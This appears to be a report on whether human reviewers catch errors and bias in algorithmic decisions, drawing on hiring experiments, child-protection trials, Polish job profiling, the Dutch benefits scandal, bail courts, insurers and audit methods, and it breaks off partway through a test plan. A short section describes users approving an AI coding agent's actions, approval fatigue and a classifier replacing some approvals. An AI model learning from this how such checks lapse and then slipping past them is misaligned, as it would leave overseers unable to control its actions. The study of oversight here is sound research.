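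The reviewers were confident that they could judge a person's circumstances better than an AI could, particularly in an interview. The experiment found no evidence of this, but it gave them little chance to show it because they saw only a score for each interview. They also complained that they never learned how their choices had turned out. A lender eventually finds out whether a customer repays, but a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done.

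The professionals' accounts of how they used the AI were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it. Users of the generic AI and users of the fair AI rated their systems equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they had. An organisation therefore cannot find out by asking its reviewers whether they depend too much on a system.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

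Reviewers can fail in two ways. They may accept a machine's advice regardless of whom it concerns (automation bias), or follow it mainly when it fits their own prejudices (selective adherence).

Suppose a system recommends stopping the benefits of 50 migrants and 50 other people. An official with automation bias approves nearly all 100 recommendations. An official who adheres selectively might approve all 50 cuts for migrants but look for reasons to spare the others, and override 20 of those recommendations. The overall override rate of 20% would look like sound, independent judgment, and only a breakdown by group would reveal the bias.

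In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc urge researchers who study government to take such biases seriously. They have tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In the first, 605 participants considered a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants gave the prediction no more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, this result doesn't rule out the possibility that people trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much.

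The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The advice gave participants an acceptable reason to act on their own prejudice.

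The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence can be reduced, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, or they may have tried to give answers that looked fair while journalists and politicians were watching.

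It is harder to say whether the professionals in Italy and Germany adhered selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. But they also found that people's preferences affected their choices about as much without an AI as with one. Someone who prefers German applicants and ignores the AI will still agree with an AI that recommends Germans. Selective adherence would mean that reviewers gave the advice more weight when it suited their prejudice, and the experiment did not find this.

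The paper describes the main pattern as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. Training reviewers only to be sceptical of machines might make them even more likely to reject fair advice.

### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

In an American experiment, people followed biased advice far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés with help from simulated AI models that favoured candidates of a particular race. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

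Participants who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that when the AI favored one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time, and that the effect was strongest for high-status jobs. When the AI was severely biased, even participants who thought its advice was poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

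Despite that headline, the university describes the participants as people, not as recruiters. The 90% is also a maximum, so it conflicts less with the 55% from Italy and Germany than it might seem to. The remaining difference may come from the candidates. When two people are equally qualified, a reviewer can find no evidence in their résumés that the AI is wrong, so its advice can decide the choice. The European professionals chose between people who differed in age, income and other ways, which gave them reasons to disagree with the AI. No experiment has varied both the candidates and the advice in a way that would settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, human review is weakest in close cases, where discrimination is also hardest to prove.

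Biased AI recommendations can affect recruiters as well as applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that harms from discrimination and harms to autonomy can reinforce each other, and that regulation has largely neglected autonomy. A recruiter who would have treated candidates equally ends up acting on a preference she does not share, while believing she is still using her own judgement.

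### Clinicians reading knee scans

Hiring experiments rarely have a right answer for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this makes automation bias difficult to prove, because it may be impossible to say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Medical diagnosis is easier to study because a reviewer's answer can be checked against a fact, such as whether a ligament is torn.

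Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for anterior cruciate ligament ruptures on knee MRI scans. In this randomised crossover study, the same clinicians worked both with and without AI, in random order. This design helps researchers identify automation bias because they can check whether someone who made an error with AI had been right without it. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias.

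That figure is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, so it does not show that the AI did more harm than good. Suppose the clinicians had made 100 errors on their own and 40 with the AI. About 18 of the 40 would be due to automation bias, but patients as a group would be much better off. The 18 patients whom the AI's advice harmed might still object to its use, and the hospital would want to prevent those errors.

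The finding also concerns malfunctions, since the AI was wrong about the ligament. Learning to catch every such error would not prepare a clinician for a system that was right about the ligament but was used to deny somebody insurance.

### Attempts to improve reviewers

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that it is enough to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, because the system's design and the way work is organised also cause the bias. A provider can explain the risk in its manual, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a day.

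The European experiment gives some support to this doubt. Every user of the generic AI received a warning that it might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices. However, no group used the generic AI without a warning, so the size of the warning's effect is unknown, and discrimination might have been worse without it.

The study also cannot estimate the effect of explanations, because everyone who used an AI saw how it had graded each characteristic. Several workshop participants still felt they did not understand the reasons for the grades. They also thought the AI simply added up separate characteristics, whereas a human would see how these fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues believe the explanations created this impression by presenting a complex model as a simple sum.

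Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit association test before showing them any résumés. This timed sorting exercise is meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking it made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. That is a useful effect for a test that takes a few minutes, but it is small compared with the shifts that the biased AI caused. The experiment measured the effect straight after the test, and a recruiter who took it once, on joining a company, might have forgotten about it by the following month.

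None of the hiring or lending experiments tested whether reviewers do better if they decide before seeing the advice. The European researchers came closest, asking professionals which characteristics they valued before showing them any applicants. But every participant answered these questions, and then saw the AI's grades next to the applicants' details.

The experiments also did not compare trained with untrained reviewers. Ordinary experience does not seem to substitute for training. More than half of the European professionals often used decision support systems at work, but as a group they did no better than chance.

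Changing the AI's advice had a clearer effect than any attempt to change the reviewers. Leaving gender and nationality out of the AI removed the gap between men and women in the professionals' choices, which had been about 54% to 46%. It also reduced the AI's measured accuracy from about 91% to 85% and did not address German professionals' existing preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends combining fairer systems with guidance on overrides, monitoring of final decisions, and feedback to reviewers on their performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test the guidance, monitoring or feedback.

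Experiments on human reviewers should count the good advice that reviewers reject as well as the bad advice they catch. Suppose 10 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, and an untrained reviewer rejects 2 of those and 5 of the sound ones. After training, she rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 40 of the sound ones. If a trial counted only the wrong recommendations she caught, training would appear to have tripled her success, although she now makes 44 mistakes instead of 13.

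### What the experiments leave out

The stakes in these studies were low. A professional in the European experiment earned about €4 to €6, and the person they hired received a wage of €4.30. In actual lending, a loan officer can lose a bonus and an applicant can lose a home. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, or they might make it safer to agree with the system, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone.

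Twelve pairs of applicants are also too few for participants to get used to a system, let alone bored with it. An official who has seen a system give sensible advice every day for a year may have stopped looking closely, so the low rate of agreement in the European experiment could be a poor guide to what happens at work. The participants had no backlog either. An experiment that gave people six minutes for a file that needs 25 would probably find more automation bias.

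Reviewers at work also have colleagues and managers. The interviews suggest that these matter a great deal, since people said they would put their employer's instructions ahead of their own doubts. A participant who chose between two strangers on a screen had no team leader asking why she overrode the system so often, and no colleague who had noticed the same odd pattern in other files. The team leader would discourage good overrides and the colleague would encourage them, so it is hard to guess in which direction the two together would shift the results.

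Applicants in the experiments could not explain a low income, correct a mistake or appeal. In practice, an appeal may expose a wrong that the first reviewer missed, and a reviewer who expects one may take more care. Because applicants could not respond, the experiments measured only who was chosen. They could not detect the wrong done to a person whose case nobody considers, because a participant who would have ignored an applicant's explanation produced the same data as one who would have listened.

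## Human review in agencies, courts and companies

Studies of reviewers at work are more realistic than laboratory experiments but harder to interpret, because researchers can rarely choose who sees a system's advice and often cannot tell what the right decision was. Some of the best evidence comes from child protection agencies in the United States, a few of which have let researchers withhold risk scores at random or record staff discussing the scores.

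### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When teachers, doctors or neighbours suspect child abuse or neglect, they call a hotline, and agency staff decide whether to send an investigator. Failing to investigate can leave a child in danger, but families can be frightened and stigmatised by a needless investigation. Several counties now show staff a score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records about the family. The score mainly reflects how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years.

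Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced such a score in August 2016. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the families with the highest predicted risk of removal. A technical fault made some database searches wrongly return zero, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the staff's decisions.

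Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. If a family's correct score was in the highest-risk group, staff were about equally likely to investigate the family whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff did less well with families whom the system had wrongly placed in the highest-risk group. They investigated 57% of these families, compared with 66% of all families placed in that group. Staff might have investigated some of the wrongly placed families anyway, since they investigated around 45% of all referrals.

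De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the successes. Staff could still open the original records, which often held the correct information, and they had learned to judge cases before the score existed. New recruits who have always had a score might not do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. If staff had seen a list of the factors behind each one, they might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have decided that they did not need to look at the records.

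The study measures success against the score a working system would have shown, which may not indicate the right decision about a family. In a second analysis of the same county, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined how staff affected racial differences. They compared actual decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the agency investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk.

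| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff therefore kept the tool from widening the gap but barely narrowed the existing one. The comparison is also slightly biased against the tool, because the hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, well above the rate for staff. A stricter threshold might have produced a different gap.

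It is unclear whether staff or the tool made more accurate decisions. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points. After the county supplied corrected data, staff were more accurate by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result was conclusive. They also question this measure of accuracy, because the tool predicts later events such as removal from home, whereas staff may be trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

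### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, tested whether a similar score helped children. For 17 months from November 2020, a large Colorado county randomly chose which families' scores its staff would see. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families who were reported again stayed in their original group.

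Teams of about six people met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. They knew what the score did and did not take into account, and they were free to ignore it. The score appears in their notes for at least 73% of the cases where they could have seen it.

The researchers linked the referrals to hospital records for 3,431 of the children. Those whose teams could see the score went on to have 29% fewer injury-related hospital visits, a fall of 0.06 visits per child from an average of 0.21. Neither total hospital visits nor visits in which doctors recorded maltreatment fell significantly, but the maltreatment visits were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

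Staff achieved this by choosing better which referrals to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children who scored highly. But when staff had the score, investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, and the children whom staff decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards.

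The score may have helped because it summarised the family's history, leaving staff more attention for the caller's account, which the tool did not use. The evidence for this is in the discussion notes, where teams with the score were slightly more likely to mention siblings, custody arrangements and whether a problem was new. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

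The trial compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, so it measured the value of adding an algorithm to human judgement, not the value of adding a reviewer to an algorithm. Legal requirements ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Staff with the score still did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also calculated that requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, for a modest gain.

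The score also seems to have reduced racial differences. Without it, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children.

### How staff discuss a score

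In Douglas County, also in Colorado, researchers recorded teams using a tool of the same kind. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 referrals, only some of which came with a score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, though a few referrals took one minute and one took 40.

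When a score matched the team's decision, staff welcomed it and moved on. They paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. One person said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their decision, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to a particular risk, such as alcohol, or had no information about the family's present circumstances.

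Some of these objections were sound. In one case, the team thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Others were guesswork. Staff sometimes assumed a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Everyone had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

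Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 led staff to contact colleagues already dealing with the child. Across all scored referrals, they found no significant link between the score and the decision.

These teams clearly did not show automation bias, but they may also have gained little from the tool. This may be partly because of when they saw the score. In Douglas County, staff were supposed to reach a provisional decision before looking at it. In the randomised trial, someone read the score aloud after the caller's account and before the team decided. Deciding first protects reviewers from a bad score, but it may also keep them from using a good one to direct their attention. The counties differed in other ways, so a trial would have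 to vary the order to test this.

Any effect may also weaken over time. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county whose software could display the score only at morning meetings, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one child in one referral. Staff with access to the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk families and sent some others for a less intrusive assessment. These effects weakened over time, and the effect on the overall rate of investigation was mostly not significant.

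This evidence is weaker than the trial's. Morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases, and the researchers lacked the records to compare the two teams before the tool arrived. Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool, though that would hardly explain such modest results.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I could get job-search help and a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III had no right to the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reported that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

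The algorithm used 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, and a staff member answered the other 16 while interviewing the unemployed person. A hidden formula then scored the answers and recommended a profile. Staff had the final say, but they changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). In early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the share was just under 1%.

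*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff in the Polish job centres were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The job centres provide examples of all four.

- **Policy.** The labour ministry described the tool as advisory, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. Staff who overrode the tool often would have worked against the second aim.
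- **Organisation.** Staff mostly lacked the time to consider the recommendations in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.
- **Professionalism.** Individuals differed in how far they felt responsible for the decision and in how willing they were to work around the tool.
- **Technology.** The software asked for a reason only when staff disagreed with its recommendation, and it did not show them how it had calculated the profile.

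The need to justify an override cannot fully explain why staff accept a system's output. In Allegheny County, staff chose not to investigate about a third of the families in the highest-risk group, although each of those decisions needed a supervisor's approval. They had a caller's account, which the agency expected them to weigh alongside the score. Polish staff had interviewed the person concerned, but the software had already turned the interview into multiple-choice answers.

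The override rate also understates how much Polish staff intervened, because some adjusted the answers they typed in to get the profile they wanted. This may have helped the person being profiled, but the records would then show staff agreeing with the algorithm, and nobody could learn from them that it had given the wrong result. A low override rate can therefore mean that staff disagreed without recording it, as well as that they were inattentive.

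Staff could not have corrected the most serious fault anyway. By law, the profile was supposed to secure help suited to each person's needs, but internal documents show that the ministry had adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed in planned proportions. The target was at first 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The ministry later changed it to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling the public. The questionnaire also treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written contract.

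These were ethical harms in the design of the scheme, and a reviewer looking at one person's profile could not discover the quotas. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling also deprived the people affected of a right of appeal. The details emerged because a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to the scoring rules in court. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the scheme breached data protection standards because the rules on personal data should have been in the statute itself. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

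### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud or for repayments they could not afford. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to select applications for checks. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor and passed the highest-scoring applications to an official.

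The official had to examine the application by hand but was not told why the model had given it a high score. This made it almost impossible to notice that nationality had played a part. It also left the official without a specific question to answer, such as whether a family's reported childcare hours are too high, which an official can check before closing the case. An official who sees only a warning has to search the whole file for a fault, and in a complicated benefit scheme there is often a small one to find.

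The tax authority demanded the return of a whole year's benefit if a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or could not document them. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so even a conscientious official who found a trivial error might have believed that the law required full repayment.

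Much of the injustice did not depend on the model. In one early case, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She had enough time and information to recognise the wrong but lacked the power to stop it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

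### Judges and risk scores

Judges have more independence than almost any other reviewer. In many American courts, they receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but they also hear the case and can depart from any recommendation.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases increased only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another Kentucky study, by the economist Alex Albright, in which the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, which looks much like selective adherence.

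*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations when they overrode them. Ninety percent of the judges did not, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

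A randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that seeing a risk score did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate, but that letting the algorithm decide instead would have made them worse. However, the study followed only one judge, who may have been better than most.

These studies mostly measure accuracy by whether a released defendant fails to appear or commits another crime, so a merciful decision can count as a mistake. In Virginia, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people score highly because youth is a good predictor of reoffending. But many people think youth also makes an offender less blameworthy, and a judge who acts on this belief may be right to depart from an accurate prediction.

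### Health insurers

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare claims with lists of diagnoses it accepted for certain tests and procedures. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the refusal, often without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

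Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures and did not use AI. Patients sued the company in California that July. Whether or not the process used AI, the example shows that a doctor's signature may not mean the doctor reviewed the claim. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, so Cigna could not have run the process at that speed if its doctors had read the files.

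Another insurer, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients' lawyers allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says its staff use the tool only as a guide and base decisions on the terms of the patient's cover. But the medical news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length. Such a target may prevent reviewers from departing from the prediction even when they have the authority to do so. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to proceed.

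Several states have responded with new laws. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, taking the patient's history and circumstances into account. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, addresses batch signing more directly by requiring a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, and Cigna's refusals already carried a doctor's signature, so the laws' effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask to see how long doctors had the files open.

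It is unclear whether these laws have reduced wrongful refusals, but appeals could provide some evidence. According to the health policy organisation KFF, private insurers in the federal Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of the decisions they reconsidered. The figures include refusals that did not involve AI, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. But a regulator could compare the reversal rate before and after a law took effect. If clinicians had started reading the files properly, they should be catching more of these mistakes before anyone appeals.

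### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Agents often ask for permission before a step that could do damage. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

This figure alone cannot show whether the users were careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who approves 93 of the 100 might have refused the harmful one or might have approved it. But Anthropic was worried about "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve, and it introduced an automatic classifier to take over some of the decisions.

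In a separate 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the figures do not show whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

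Reviewing the finished work takes time too. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more code changes than other teams, but their reviews took 91% longer. The teams may have differed in other ways, so AI may not be the only cause. An employer that counts only the additional code will overlook the work of checking it.

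Programmers can run tests and usually undo a bad change, but other reviewers lack these advantages. An agent in a personnel department might ask for permission to send 40 rejection letters. The manager could check the addresses and press "approve" without considering any of the applicants, and nobody can take back a letter once the applicant has read it. For such decisions, the agent's request would need to include each applicant's case.

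### Where review helped

No study has compared these settings directly, and they differ in many ways besides how the review is designed, so the table can only suggest what mattered.

| Setting | Time for a case | What reviewers could check | Pressure against overriding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection, Colorado trial | Usually less than 15 minutes | The call and the family's records | Little; staff could ignore the score | Fewer injuries when staff had the score |
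| Child protection, Allegheny County | Not reported | The call and the original records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Staff caught many scores that were too low |
| Polish job centres | Too little, according to staff | The interview, but not the formula | Written reasons; fear of supervisors | Fewer than 4% of profiles changed |
| Dutch tax authority | Not reported | The file, but not the reason for the high score | A harsh repayment rule | Review failed to protect parents |
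| American bail courts | Varies | The hearing and the case file | Little; judges are independent | One judge in ten improved on the algorithm |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average | The patient's file, often unopened | Processing in batches | Review was a formality |

Independent information is the clearest factor in whether human review works. Child protection staff could compare the score with a caller's account and the original records. The Dutch officials also had a file, but they were given no reason for the warning, so they could not tell what to compare the warning with. Reviewers also need time to use the information, as the case of Cigna's doctors shows, but extra time does not guarantee that they will reconsider. The teams in Douglas County had 12 minutes for an average case and hardly ever changed their minds.

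Reviewers needed the authority to act, but authority alone did not ensure good decisions. The Dutch legal adviser saw the problem but could not act on it. Most of the bail judges had the authority and used it badly. Working in a group might have helped the child protection teams, because a member who doubted the score or the team's own view could say so before the decision. None of the studies tested this by comparing teams with people working alone.

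Reliable feedback was scarce almost everywhere. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits another crime, but can never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Child protection staff face the same problem when they decide not to investigate and hear nothing more. Reviewers who learn only about their most visible mistakes may become too cautious, which fits the finding that the weaker judges overreacted to striking events. An agency could reduce the problem by regularly sending staff the outcomes of all their cases, including the uneventful ones. In Colorado, the researchers had to link child protection data to hospital records to find out how the children had fared, and the staff who made the decisions did not have this information.

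## Testing oversight and withdrawing a system

Human review has worked in some places and failed in others, so an organisation cannot assume that its own reviewers will protect anyone. Governments often make this assumption, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). The paper surveys 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public sector algorithms, including laws, official guidance and court rulings.

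Green's first claim is that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. London police using live face recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Training and explicit instructions to check a system have not eliminated automation bias, and explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Green also gives a structural reason, from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An organisation usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

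This is too strong as a general rule. Staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges, and the results of the Colorado trial came out after he wrote. The structural reason applies mainly to prediction. Even an official who predicts less accurately than the system can learn that a claimant missed her appointments because she was in hospital. But the evidence is mixed enough that nobody should presume oversight works, and that is sufficient to support Green's remedy.

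Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of rearrest, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the score's errors and biases, and upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial court would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough and whether an algorithm should influence sentences at all. This criticism of the ruling is convincing, but it doesn't show how many agencies would have dropped their systems without an oversight rule, which a survey of policies cannot measure.

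Green's third claim is that oversight shifts blame onto the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. It was fair to hold the officers responsible for investigating badly, but the chief and the suppliers had given them an unreliable tool.

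For ethical harms, Green's most important point is that even perfect reviewers would not change a system's aim, and that their success would make it harder to argue that nobody should use the system.

### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is. It then considers how much the decision depends on human discretion and how far tests and published details show that the algorithm can be trusted.

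| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm not trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| **Algorithm trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who will use the system, and continuing to monitor it after launch. The public or an elected body then reviews the justification and decides whether the agency may go ahead. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

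One objection to this plan is that laboratory results may not carry over to an office with a backlog, so any approval should be provisional. Elected bodies can also fail to protect unpopular people, and a council might readily approve intrusive checks on benefit claimants. The red lines are meant to prevent this, but somebody has to set and enforce them against the council. Private employers have no council to ask, although a regulator or staff representatives could play a similar role.

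The plan also requires evidence only for the algorithm. If an agency cannot show that an algorithm helps, its officials keep making decisions as before, and nobody has to show that those decisions are fair. An agency should therefore test its existing process too, which would give it a baseline for judging the algorithm.

### What to check

An auditor can test oversight with a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect checklists to be cheaper but possibly ineffective. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that reviewers attended a course on automation bias, but not whether anyone would press the button. Experiments can show this, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues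 suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight and is a useful starting point for testing it. The table pairs each assumption with a way to check it.

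| Mistaken assumption | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Look at how it handled recent cases unlike its training data |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Submit some and count how many it passes on |
| Its output does not influence the reviewer | Give other reviewers the same files without the output |
| No decision is automated if a person supervises | Count the decisions for which nobody opened the file |
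| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Find out what happened after recent overrides |
| People and machines do better together | Compare the combination with each of them alone |
| Reviewers have the tools to override | Time an override and an acceptance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Test reviewers with and without them, on wrong advice too |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Count the errors that remain after review |
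| Reviewers know what to do | Ask several of them separately when they should override |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Test them late in a shift, with a full caseload |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Examine their targets, and compare overrides between groups of claimants |

Explanations do not always help, contrary to one of these assumptions. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS cites, wrong advice about antidepressants did more damage when it came with a simple explanation. A formal advisory body can also lack authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change it.

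### Running the test

In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) recommends a written test plan. The plan should state how the organisation will choose cases, how many it will use, and what error rate it will tolerate. A thorough test of the benefits office's reviewers would have five parts.

1. **Plant cases with known answers.** Airport security software already does this, by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling screeners whether they spotted them. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The benefits office should invent claimants, so that the test cannot stop a real person's money.
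2. **Record the time spent on each case.** The office should look at the whole range, because a few long reviews can produce a respectable average even if most files were open for ten seconds.
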